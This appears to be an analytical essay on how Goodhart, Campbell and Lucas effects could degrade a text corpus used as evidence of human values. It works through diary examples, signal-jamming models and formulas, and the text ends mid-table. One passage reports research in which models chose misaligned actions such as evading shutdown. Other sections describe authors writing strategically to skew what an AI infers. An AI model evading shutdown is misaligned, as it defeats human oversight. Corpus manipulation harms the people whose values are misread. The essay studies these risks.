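# Goodhart and Campbell Effects When a Text Corpus Becomes the Measure of Human Values

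## How can a body of writing be evidence of human values?

A corpus is the body of text from which an AI system learns or draws conclusions. One proposal for aligning AI systems, or getting them to act in keeping with what people value, is to let them infer those values from a corpus of human writing. The proposal assumes that writing is evidence of the writer's values. This assumption looks fairly safe for a letter written in 1850, whose author had no idea that a machine would ever read it, but it is less safe for a blog post whose author expects an AI system to read it and draw conclusions about what humans want.

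Inferring human values from evidence appeals to researchers partly because nobody has a satisfactory list of them. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), alignment research seldom tries to say what values are. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that needs no such list because a machine observes behaviour and infers the goal behind it. A household robot that sees its owner get up, make coffee and then look happy should learn that coffee is part of what the owner values in the morning. Russell said that books, films and the web hold far more evidence of this kind, because they record what people do and what others think of it, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why."

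### An ambitious reader and a modest one

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the most ambitious plan for acting on inferred values, which is to make coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) the goal of a superintelligent AI. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and better, and had become more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that different people's wishes would then agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. The AI has to estimate how much people care as well as what they care about, because a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*,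 presents CEV as far too hard for anyone's first advanced AI and perhaps suitable for a second.

To extrapolate Fred's wishes, the AI needs to know a good deal about Fred. Yudkowsky suggested a complete readout of Fred's brain state or an approximate model of his mind. Nobody can take such a readout, and an approximate model has to be built from things Fred has done, said or written. A corpus is therefore evidence that a builder could have, though it isn't part of the definition of CEV.

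In pretraining, developers give today's language models an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust each model's internal numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues. No one tells the model what people value, but it will predict the next line of a complaint or a love letter better if it has learned something about what such writers care about. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because human text played such a large part in its training.

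Developers then use alignment training to make the model answer as they want. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also train the model on example conversations and written principles.

A trained model can also be used to read text for the values it expresses. *EAVIT* (2025) used language models to identify the human values behind pieces of text and reported better results than earlier methods. It suggested uses in psychology, social network analysis and alignment. This falls far short of extrapolating anyone's volition, but it makes the same basic inference from text to what someone cares about.

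### What makes a text good evidence

Evidential value is how far a text should move a reader's belief about its author's values. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text is under two hypotheses about the author:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{author holds the value})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{author does not})}$$

A woman writes in her diary that she is furious with her sister for reading her letters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of diarists who value privacy write something like this in a given year, compared with 2% of diarists who don't. The ratio is ten, and a reader multiplies their prior odds that the woman values privacy by that ratio. A reader who starts at even odds ends at ten to one, or about 91% confidence. One who starts at one to four ends at ten to four, or about 71%. How common such entries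 are makes no difference by itself, since 0.2% and 0.02% would give the same ratio. If both kinds of diarist are equally likely to write an entry, the ratio is one and the entry should not change the reader's confidence, however sincere it is.

Now suppose diarists learn that an AI system reads diaries to find out how much privacy people want, and that policy will follow its findings. Those who value privacy have a reason to write the furious entry whether or not anything happened with the letters. So do some who do not care about privacy, such as a man who sells safes. If 10% of each group write the entry regardless and everyone else writes as before, the entry's probability becomes 28% among those who value privacy (the 10%, plus a fifth of the remaining 90%) and 11.8% among those who do not.

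| Share of each group that writes the entry regardless | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 7.0 | 87% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

The ratio falls fast at the start because the entry was valuable for being rare among people who do not care about privacy. Only 2% of them wrote it, so one more percentage point of pretenders raises that figure by about half, while hardly changing the 20% among people who do care.

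More text of the same kind does not fix this. If each diarist's entries are independent given her values, two furious entries from the undisturbed diaries give a ratio of 100. If 10% of each group will write as many such entries as it takes, two entries give a ratio of only about 1.4, less than the 2.4 for one, because a diarist with two furious entries is probably one of the 10%.

A motive to write something does not always ruin it as evidence. The effect depends on who responds to the motive and by how much. If the news doubled everyone's chance of writing the entry, to 40% and 4%, the ratio would still be ten. If 10% of those who value privacy wrote the entry regardless, and those who do not value it did not respond at all, the ratio would rise to 14.

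### Values held, professed and aspired to

"Valuing privacy" can mean at least three things, though the diary example treats it as one. A person holds the values that govern her choices, professes the values she states to others or to herself, and aspires to the values she wishes governed her choices. For example, she may say that she has nothing to hide, refuse every shop that asks for her telephone number, and wish she were more relaxed about privacy.

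Yudkowsky gives a grimmer example, in which Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. A look inside Fred's mind would show that his professed motive, protecting others, is a rationalisation and that he is acting out of hatred for Steve. It would also show that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who does not hate. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, since a less hateful Fred would look back on the plan with horror.

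CEV thus aims for something close to the values people aspire to. Yudkowsky separates the "human", what people are, from the "humane", what they wish they were, and wants the extrapolation to include both. It starts from held values, and even an aspiration has to survive better information. Fred, for example, imagines his future self as a celestial being of pure energy, and he still wishes to stop hating after he learns that this is a myth. Professed values matter only as evidence of held and aspired-to values, and they are often poor evidence. Arbital's example is a campaigner against green shoes who sincerely believes that he acts from goodness of heart, but who would change his mind if he could see how much of his motive was bitterness towards people who wear them.

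A corpus contains many statements of the values people profess. It shows the values they hold mostly indirectly, through accounts of what they did, and their aspirations are hard to tell apart from what they profess. This makes it risky for a reader to simply discount text in which authors seem better than they are. Someone who writes more generously than she lives may be putting on a show, or she may be honestly describing the person she would like to be. The two texts may be identical word for word, and both mislead a reader who wants only held values, but the honest one is the kind of evidence needed for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

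### Evidence and training material

So far, the corpus has been evidence that a reader uses to draw conclusions about authors. Developers also use text to pretrain language models, and that text can shape how a model behaves whether or not anyone, human or machine, ever asks what its authors valued. A historian can read a thousand sermons as evidence of what a village believed without being converted by them, but pretraining on those sermons changes the model itself.

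The strength of this shaping is still disputed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI systems. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI must choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as evading shutdown. On the scenarios derived from articles, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on a second set of scenarios for which the researchers had written no matching documents. Documents about badly behaved AIs had a much weaker effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set and not at all on the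 second. The gap between the ordinary model and the one with added good examples persisted after identical alignment training, at 34% against 9% when the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct.

A larger-scale follow-up, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), was less encouraging. Researchers trained models the size of the company's o4-mini on documents from the same collection, after pretraining and before further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The expected differences appeared on the multiple-choice scenarios, but they were smaller. On more realistic tests, which involved conversations and tasks carried out as an agent, models given the good and the bad examples behaved similarly. On one benchmark, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs did better. The results suggest that text about conduct most reliably changes a model's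 answers to questions that resemble the text. They do not refute Tice and colleagues, who used over five billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), while OpenAI used about 340 million and added them at a later stage.

Both experiments used stories about AIs rather than people's ordinary writing about their lives, so they bear only indirectly on what a corpus of human values does to a model. Their documents were also synthetic, written to shape the model, which developers now do openly. Anthropic trains Claude with a written constitution that it says "directly shapes Claude's behavior". *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values because they had earlier been trained on documents about different specifications. Later training can also have a strong effect. *Reinforcement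 learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reported that rewarding beneficial conduct in realistic scenarios improved it well beyond the areas covered in training. An outside author who hopes to shape a model through its pretraining text has to take into account everything the developer trains it on afterwards.

Authors can intend their writing as training material or as evidence of views they want counted. *Writing For The AIs*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, separates the corresponding hopes: that a model will come to believe the author's arguments, and that a later AI will know the author well enough to simulate them and ask for their opinion. The same essay might serve both purposes, but one can fail without the other. An AI that recognized the author's exaggerations would discount the essay as evidence, while the same exaggerations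 might still have some effect on another model pretrained on it.

### What awareness could damage

An author is "aware" if she believes that AI systems will read her text as evidence of human values. Her "natural text" is what she would have written without that belief, and "strategic writing" departs from it to change what the AI concludes. The central question is whether writing remains reliable evidence of values once authors are aware.

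People's behaviour can be better evidence of their values when they know an AI is learning from it. Russell's slides *AI: The Story So Far* describe a game between a human who knows what she values and a robot that aims to fulfil those values but does not know what they are. The human does best by teaching the robot, which may mean acting differently from how she would act alone, and the robot learns more from this than from her ordinary behaviour. But the game has only one human, whereas a corpus has millions of authors who want different things from the same AI. Authors who expect the AI to balance their wishes against other people's have a reason to overstate their own.

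If enough of them do so, the text becomes a worse measure of their values. Their values haven't changed, but the likelihood ratios fall, as they did for the diary. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe how measures become less reliable when something depends on them.

The values themselves might also change. People who write for years the way an AI system rewards may come to believe what they write, and people who hear from such a system what humanity values may adjust their own views to match. Their writing would then reflect their values again, and a system that checked its likelihood ratios would find them accurate. But the values it detected would no longer be the ones people had before it began reading.

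## What do Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the Lucas critique say about such evidence?

In the mid-1970s two economists and a psychologist, working on different problems, argued that patterns in social data can stop holding once somebody acts on them. None of them was writing about text, and their accounts of what fails and why differ, so their claims do not all apply equally well to a corpus.

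### Goodhart and the money supply

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, presented his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers a year later and lists Goodhart's as the first to mention the law. In that paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Goodhart examined Britain's troubles with a new approach to managing money and credit adopted in 1971.

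Goodhart later described what prompted the law, in an account that a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so each picked a measure of the money supply that it hoped to manage. This was usually the measure with the steadiest past relationship to national income in money terms, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. He concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

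He meant this as a humorous aside, and he says it rested on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. The evidence is thin, and he acknowledged that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships anyway. Comparing the chosen measures with the others partly answers that objection, since the same shocks hit both. But the banks had chosen the measures with the best records, and a very good record is usually partly due to luck, so some of the decline would probably have happened even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

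The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). She was writing about the auditing of British universities, and her example was the upper second-class degree, which reveals less about individual students the more everyone expects to get one. In the terms of the diary example, the degree's likelihood ratio moves towards one.

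Goodhart's own claim was about a relationship between two quantities. Statisticians could count money as accurately in 1975 as before, but the count no longer tracked income in the same way. A corpus could fail similarly if it reproduced diaries perfectly but the diaries became less connected to their authors' values. Strathern's wording is also more absolute than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. Hers applies only where somebody has set a target, and an AI system that reads diaries to learn about privacy sets no target for diarists. Even Goodhart's version fits this case awkwardly, because the central banks were trying to change the quantity they watched, whereas a system that is only trying to learn what people value has no need to change the text.

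The popular version of Goodhart's law leaves out his point that authorities who have announced a target want to claim success. If they notice that someone they regulate is manipulating the result, they may ignore it. A developer that had promised a system guided by human values would have a similar reason not to search very hard for strategic writing.

### Campbell's two claims

The psychologist Donald Campbell's argument applies whenever people use an indicator to make decisions, even if the indicator is not a target. Campbell (1976) argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use an indicator this way, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these "two laws", although most later writers treat them as one.

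His clearest example is the school achievement test. He thought these tests could be valuable indicators of what pupils had learned, as long as teachers were aiming at general competence. Once teachers aim at the scores, the scores lose their value as indicators and the teaching gets worse. In Texarkana, private contractors who gave extra lessons to struggling pupils were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. They taught the answers to items that would appear on the final test, and defended this by saying that they had agreed to raise scores on that test.

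ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* adds some evidence from later American testing. When scores rise on high-stakes tests, the same gains do not seem to appear on lower-stakes tests, though they should if pupils had learned more. The article summarizes Campbell's law as the claim that higher stakes make a measure less valid, which omits the law's other claim, that the pressure also damages the teaching itself.

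The two kinds of harm can occur separately. A clerk who alters test scores makes the scores inaccurate without changing the lessons. A school that replaces music with arithmetic drill may harm its pupils' education even though their arithmetic scores remain accurate. Campbell's police example contains both. Some departments came under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, and officers could do so by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Officers also gave burglars lighter punishment for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some that one researcher believed the burglars had not committed.

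When the indicator is a corpus, people corrupt it by writing strategically, which makes the text worse evidence of their values even though those values have not changed. The process itself would be distorted if reading the corpus to measure people's values changed those values. Strathern made a similar point about universities when she wrote that audit "jeopardizes the life it audits".

Campbell's discussion of opinion surveys comes closest to the case of authors who know they are being measured. He expected that American respondents would soon have to be told what a survey was for before they answered, and would be free to use the results politically. He predicted that politically sophisticated neighbourhoods would see campaigns to make people answer in a particular way, exaggerated complaints, conformity with the published results of earlier surveys, and something like ballot-box stuffing.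 He still thought surveys would be useful with proper safeguards.

Campbell described his evidence for the general laws as mostly anecdotal. He compared Chicago's election results, which people distrusted despite elaborate precautions, with its census figures, which they trusted although cheating would have been easy. He thought this was because votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. But he also said the cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, even though it was already regularly used in political decisions. Use in decisions is therefore not enough to ruin an indicator. It probably matters who supplies the data. The Texarkana contractors could directly affect the scores that determined their pay, whereas a worker whose wages follow the cost of living has little influence over the prices that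 officials record. Authors with a stake in what an AI system concludes are more like the contractors, because they write the evidence themselves.

### Lucas and the changing meaning of words

Goodhart thought that his law captured the core of a better-developed argument by the economist Robert Lucas, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists had been estimating from past data how households and firms behave, and then using the estimates to predict what different policies would do. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote their kind of model as

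$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ stands for policy and other outside influences, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. The numbers in $\theta$ summarise how people behave. To test a policy, economists changed $x$ and left $\theta$ alone. Lucas objected that people decide what to do partly on the basis of what they expect, and a new policy gives them something new to expect. Changing $x$ therefore changes $\theta$ as well.

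One of his examples concerns inflation and output. A supplier sees the price of her product rise but cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. She treats part of the rise as extra demand and produces more. Added up across all suppliers, this gives

$$\text{output} = \text{normal output} + k \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

with $k$ positive. While expected inflation stays the same, an economist will find that years of higher inflation are also years of higher output. A government might conclude that it can buy more output with permanently higher inflation. But suppliers will come to expect the higher rate, the term in brackets will return to zero on average, and the extra output will disappear.

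The relationship between values and words can shift in the same way. The likelihood ratio in the diary example came from diarists who thought no machine was reading, and it may not hold once diarists know that one is. A naive reader's reading rule, its method for drawing conclusions about values from texts, would still use that ratio and so treat aware text as natural text.

An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would have to estimate strength of feeling, which is a close counterpart to inflation. Suppose the AI learned from natural text that people who write "I can't bear it" care more than people who write "I don't like it". Once authors know that strength counts, more of them will choose the stronger phrase. A naive AI would conclude that people had started to care more about nearly everything. An AI that expected the change would respond only to language stronger than it expected. If every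 author exaggerated equally, it could subtract the exaggeration, but this is harder to correct for when authors exaggerate by different amounts.

Lucas thought the economists' models made good short-term forecasts that were likely to improve, partly because forecasters kept adjusting the models to recent errors. But he argued that this success gave no reason to trust the models about the effects of a new policy. Similarly, a language model might predict the next line of an ordinary diary extremely well and still be wrong about what diarists would write after learning how the system would use their diaries. Retraining on their new entries would improve its predictions of their words but might not show which writers meant them.

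### Modelling how authors respond

Lucas's remedy was to treat behaviour as dependent on the policy rule. If $\lambda$ describes the rule, the economist should replace the fixed $\theta$ with $\theta(\lambda)$ and estimate how $\theta$ changes with $\lambda$. For a corpus, $\lambda$ would be the reading rule. The reader would need a model of what authors want it to conclude, how much they care, what they believe about the rule, and how burdensome it is for them to depart from their natural text. It could then work out what people with different values would write under a given rule, and infer the authors' values from what they actually wrote.

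*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, puts the idea to use. It describes a way to run existing models on the assumption that people form expectations rationally, and applies it to different rates of money growth. An economist can usually start by assuming that a firm wants profit, but a system that reads a corpus to learn what its writers want does not know their motives in advance. It would need other evidence of those motives, such as what the writers do when they are not writing, before it could interpret their words with much confidence.

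The remedy also requires past cases of people responding to rules they understand. Lucas thought it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to accurately measure the effect of an American investment tax credit introduced in 1962, because the policy was so new that nobody could tell what rule companies believed the government was following. The first AI system to base important decisions on a corpus would be similarly new to authors.

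Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". When the authorities change policy without explanation, people respond to their own guesses about it, which an outsider cannot predict. For a corpus, this advice has a drawback, because announcing the reading rule makes more authors aware of it. Keeping the rule secret might preserve more natural text, but authors who suspected a rule would respond to what they imagined it to be, and the reader would have trouble modelling that.

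Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that Lucas's approach is itself open to the Lucas critique. Grossman responds by modelling the policymaker's choices as well as the public's. The same problem arises with text. If writers expect the reader to change its rule, they will write for the rule they think is coming, so a model of how they respond to the present one will be wrong.

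### Four ways a proxy can fail

Lucas's argument depends on people changing their behaviour, but a measure can also mislead when nobody responds to it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms, but warned that they do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed. In their basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a metric $M$, and accepts only states of the world in which $M$ is high enough. For a corpus, $G$ might be how well a proposal fits what people value, and $M$ how strongly their writing seems to favour it.

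**Regressional** failure happens because the metric contains noise:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

Suppose an AI system scores thousands of proposals for a city by how warmly residents write about them, and picks the highest. A proposal can score well because people want it or because the people who wrote about it happened to be unusually enthusiastic. The winner has probably benefited from both. If the true value $G$ and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, with averages of zero, a proposal with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2. It is still a better choice than an average proposal, but not as good as its score. This error occurs even if residents don't know about the scoring, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that it is unavoidable with any inexact metric. The central banks that chose the measure with the best record were exposed to the same error.

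**Extremal** failure happens when the system moves into conditions where the old relationship does not hold. People with jobs often write that they want more free time, and for most of them a little more would probably be good. A system that extended this pattern indefinitely might conclude that people should have no obligations at all. That could be wrong because the benefit was already levelling off too slightly for the corpus to reveal, or because life without any obligations works differently from life with a few more free evenings. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate cases, but neither requires an author to be aware of anything. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is particularly exposed to extremal failure because it asks what people would want under conditions in which none of them has ever written.

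In **causal** failure, the regulator's action breaks the connection between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills that slow the wind their builders were counting on. Suppose a developer finds that people who write affectionately to their relatives also tend to look after them, and gives everyone a writing assistant that suggests affectionate phrases. Letters become warmer, but people don't look after their relatives any more than before. This can happen even if users don't know that their letters are read as evidence of what they value, because they only have to accept the suggestions.

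**Adversarial** failure involves other people with goals of their own. One form, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider closest to Campbell's law, works as follows:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

The regulator, $R$, wants $G_R$ but sees only $M_R$, which mixes $G_R$ with something irrelevant, $X$. The other agent, $A$, wants $G_A$ and favours cases where $M_A$ is high. Let $X$ be how well people write about a proposal, relative to the average, and let $G_A$ be how much the proposal would help a fishing company. Across all proposals, $X$ is negative as often as positive, so $M_A$ is uncorrelated with $G_A$. But a reader that picks proposals with a high $M_R$ will mostly pick ones with a high $X$, and among those, $M_A$ and $G_A$ are correlated. The company can therefore exploit the reader's selection by paying good writers to support the proposals that would help it.

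This form requires awareness, or at least a belief that somebody will act on the text, because the company would otherwise have no reason to pay the writers. Another adversarial form, the cobra effect, is named after a story from colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. It requires a reward but not necessarily awareness. If a public service answered messages faster when they mentioned hardship, people might learn to mention it more often without suspecting that a system was drawing conclusions about their values. Keeping authors unaware therefore prevents only some Goodhart effects, and the regressional and extremal ones would remain even in a corpus of entirely natural text.

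### How far the analogy holds

A corpus is harder to manipulate crudely than a single number. Campbell reports that when Soviet planners judged nail factories by weight, the factories made large nails, and when planners counted nails, the factories made small ones. An author who wants to deceive a careful reader has more to arrange. The man who sells safes can write that he is furious with his sister for reading his letters, but he may also have to invent the sister, the letters and what happened at dinner the following week. Campbell himself assumed that using several imperfect indicators would help, though he noted that another researcher doubted it. The protection is weaker than it first appears, however, because the reader has to reduce all that text to a conclusion before anyone can act on it. The man only needs to make the details that the reading rule takes into account convincing,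 and he can use a language model to invent the supporting details.

With so many authors, it is difficult for any one of them to control the result. A Texarkana contractor taught a limited group of pupils, whereas one diarist can hardly change what a system concludes about humanity. Independent exaggerations in different directions may also partly cancel when the reader estimates an average. They will not cancel if an organisation asks its members to exaggerate in the same direction, as Campbell expected with surveys. Some authors also write more than others. If 10,000 residents each write one post about a fishing quota and 50 campaigners each write 100, the campaigners are about 0.5% of the authors but produce a third of the posts.

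Most people also have little to gain from distorting what they write. Distorting a diary takes effort and one diary makes little difference, so a diarist will usually go on writing about her day. This is compatible with Lucas's argument, because the best response to a new rule can be to change nothing. These weak incentives give some reason to expect that most writing on most subjects will stay close to natural text. But a small minority can do a lot of damage where honest statements are rare, as with the furious diary entries. The people with most to gain will also concentrate on the questions where the AI's conclusion affects them, so a corpus that is reliable about friendship could still be quite misleading about fishing quotas.

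Finally, people wrote much of the existing corpus before they had any reason to expect an AI system to read it. No announcement can change a letter written in 1850. The Lucas critique applies to interpreting new text with old estimates, so it does not weaken those estimates for the old text. But the letter is evidence of what its author valued in 1850, and it cannot show what people now want from technologies that did not exist then. Living people also decide which old letters to scan, translate and put online, and they may know that an AI system will read them.

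## Does strategic writing destroy the evidence or only shift it?

Letters from 1850 don't contain enough evidence to answer every question about what people want now, so an AI system that relies on a corpus will also have to read authors who know about the system. An author's push is how far, and in what direction, her text departs from what she would naturally have written. In economists' models of such situations, the damage to the evidence depends mostly on how much the push differs between authors, so a large push can be harmless and a modest one damaging.

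### When everyone pushes by the same amount

Goodhart returned to his law in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models a statistician who learns a prediction rule from people who don't know about it, then applies it to people who do. The second group wants high scores and can alter the data about themselves at a cost the statistician knows.

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a reader estimates how much people care about privacy from how often their diaries complain of intrusions. In natural diaries, each additional complaint per year goes with half a point more concern. Authors want to seem very concerned and can invent complaints, but each is harder to make up than the last, so inventing $n$ of them takes effort worth $0.05n^2$ points. An author will stop at five, because a sixth would take effort worth 0.55 points and add only 0.5 to a naive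 reader's estimate. Her five invented complaints take effort worth 1.25 points and raise that estimate by 2.5.

The naive reader overrates everybody's concern by 2.5 points. A reader that knows how hard it is to invent complaints can work out that everyone adds five, and subtract 2.5 points from every estimate. Its conclusions will then be exactly as accurate as for natural diaries.

Authors now gain nothing from their inventions, but an author who wrote honestly would be worse off, because the reader would still take 2.5 points off the estimate and conclude that she cared less than she does. Each author therefore puts in 1.25 points' worth of effort just to make the reader's estimate correct. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as "wasteful data manipulation despite the manipulation being futile", and show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy does too little to reduce the waste.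 For one family of models, Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, derive a formula for the share of the available benefit that people use up in this way when their signals reveal everything. The diaries in the example are still as good evidence of concern for privacy as they were before, but they also describe many intrusions that never happened.

Some authors may find it easier to inflate the complaints they already have than to invent new ones. If the difficulty depends on the percentage by which they exaggerate, they will all exaggerate by the same percentage, and the reader has to give each complaint less weight. Suppose authors write 31% more complaints when each one earns half a point. If the exaggeration is proportional to the weight, the reader should lower the weight to 0.4. Authors then write 25% more complaints, and 0.4 × 1.25 gives the original half point.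 Dividing the weight by 1.31 lowers it too far, because authors exaggerate less once complaints earn less.

Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general method for finding such corrections. The statistician uses the old, unaltered data to work out how people would have changed their data under each candidate rule, then chooses the rule that predicts most accurately from the changed data. This follows Lucas's advice to model how people respond to a policy, but it needs reliable information about how much effort or money the changes would take.

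Economists call this kind of futile effort signal jamming. The best-known example comes from Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which concerns workers who want to impress future employers. In the basic version,

$$\text{output} = \text{ability} + \text{effort} + \text{luck}$$

and employers can see only output. They base next year's wage on what this year's output suggests about ability, so the worker has a reason to work harder than she otherwise would. Employers expect this and subtract the effort they think she has made. Their estimate of her ability is right on average, yet she has to keep working hard, because they would mistake any slackening for a lack of ability. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some of the mathematics without changing the results qualitatively.

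In Holmstrom's model, workers know no more about their own ability than their employers do, so workers of high and low ability make the same effort. Authors, however, usually know more about their own values than a reader does. People in Hennessy and Goodhart's model also know the truth about themselves, yet the statistician can still undo their changes. A reader can do the same only if the way authors change their writing is predictable.

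For the evidence to survive, the text must also have room to shift for every writer. In the earlier diary example, the likelihood ratio fell to one when everyone wrote the furious entry, even though everyone was responding in the same way. A diary either contains such an entry or does not, so no difference remained to observe once every diary had one. Words for strength of feeling have a similar limit. If "I can't bear it" is the strongest phrase available, people who would naturally have written "I don't like it" can move up to it, but people who would have written "I can't bear it" anyway have nothing stronger to use.

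### When some authors push more than others

In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart’s Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennesy consider borrowers who can either raise a figure in their loan application by a fixed amount or leave it alone. If they all raise it, the lender can restore the accuracy of its predictions by lowering every score equally, but this doesn't work if only some borrowers raise it.

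To see how the spread of awareness matters, suppose people's concern for privacy has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A reader with no information about an individual guesses 0, and its mean squared error (the average squared difference between guess and truth) is 1. Now suppose natural text would reveal each person's concern exactly, but aware authors write as if their concern were 2 higher than it is, and awareness is unrelated to concern. The reader knows how many authors are aware, but not which ones, and uses the best straight-line rule to estimate concern from text.

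| Share of authors who are aware | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0 |

The evidence gets worse until half the authors are aware, and then recovers. The recovery depends on aware authors all pushing equally hard in the same direction, which is unlikely. People differ in how much they want to influence the reader, how well they write and how uncomfortable they are exaggerating. Gamba and Hennesy point out that even in the lending model, the lender faces two unknowns instead of one when each borrower's cost of manipulation is private.

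In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) analysed this problem for people who differ both in what they would naturally do and in how easily they can game the measure. As the stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals more about their ability to game the measure and less about what they would naturally do. Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to additional observers can make those actions less informative to existing observers. A historian who studies people's diaries could therefore learn less from them once an AI system also reads them, even if she has no connection with the system.

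### A model with numbers

A later paper, Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, makes it possible to calculate how much is lost. In the notation used here, an author writes

$$x = v + m\,b\,g$$

where $x$ is her text, reduced to a number, and $v$ is her value, which is also what her natural text would show. The other three terms make up her push. The stakes, $m$, are common to all authors. The weight, $b$, is how far the reader's conclusion moves when the text moves by one unit. Her own inclination to push is $g$, which is positive if she wants the reader to conclude more than the truth and negative if she wants it to conclude less.

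The formula follows from a trade-off. Moving her text by one unit changes the reader's conclusion by $b$, which is worth $m \times g \times b$ to her. The penalty for departing from her natural text is half the square of the distance, so each further step adds a larger penalty than the last. She stops where the penalty for the next step equals its gain, at a distance of $m \times g \times b$.

Let $v$ and $g$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose Anna cares about privacy ($v = 1$) and has no wish to influence the reader ($g = 0$), while Ben is indifferent to privacy ($v = 0$) but wants to seem concerned ($g = 1$). If $m$ and $b$ are both 1, their texts both score 1, so a reader cannot tell Anna and Ben apart by score.

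The reader's estimate is $b \times x$, so it misses the truth by $(1-b)v - mb^2g$. Squaring this and averaging over authors gives

$$\text{mean squared error} = (1-b)^2 + m^2b^4$$

The first part is the error from giving the text too little weight. The second part is the error from the authors' push. It grows quickly with the weight $b$ because a heavier weight gives authors more reason to push and passes more of their push into the estimate.

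A reader that ignores the text sets $b$ to 0 and has an error of 1. Authors then have no reason to distort anything, so they all write natural text. This makes the corpus perfect evidence of their values, but only because the reader doesn't use it.

The **naive reader** sets $b$ to 1 because it has studied natural text, in which $x$ equals $v$. Authors respond by writing $v + mg$, which the reader takes for $v$. Its error is the average of $(mg)^2$, which is $m^2$. When the stakes are 0.5, the error is 0.25, and reading the text is much better than ignoring it. At stakes of 1 it is no better, and at stakes of 3 the naive reader's error is nine times as large.

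The **adjusting reader** notices that the relationship between text and values has changed, and estimates it again. In the text that authors write in response to a weight of $b$, values contribute a variance of 1 and push contributes $m^2b^2$. The best weight for that text is the share of the total that comes from values:

$$\frac{1}{1 + m^2b^2}$$

But when the reader adopts this weight, authors change what they write, and the best weight changes again. The reader can stop adjusting only when the weight it uses is also the best weight for the text that it provokes:

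$$b = \frac{1}{1 + m^2b^2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b\,(1 + m^2b^2) = 1$$

At that point, a share $b$ of the variation in the text comes from values, and the reader's error is the remaining $1 - b$.

| Stakes ($m$) | Naive reader's error | Adjusting reader's weight ($b$) | Adjusting reader's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
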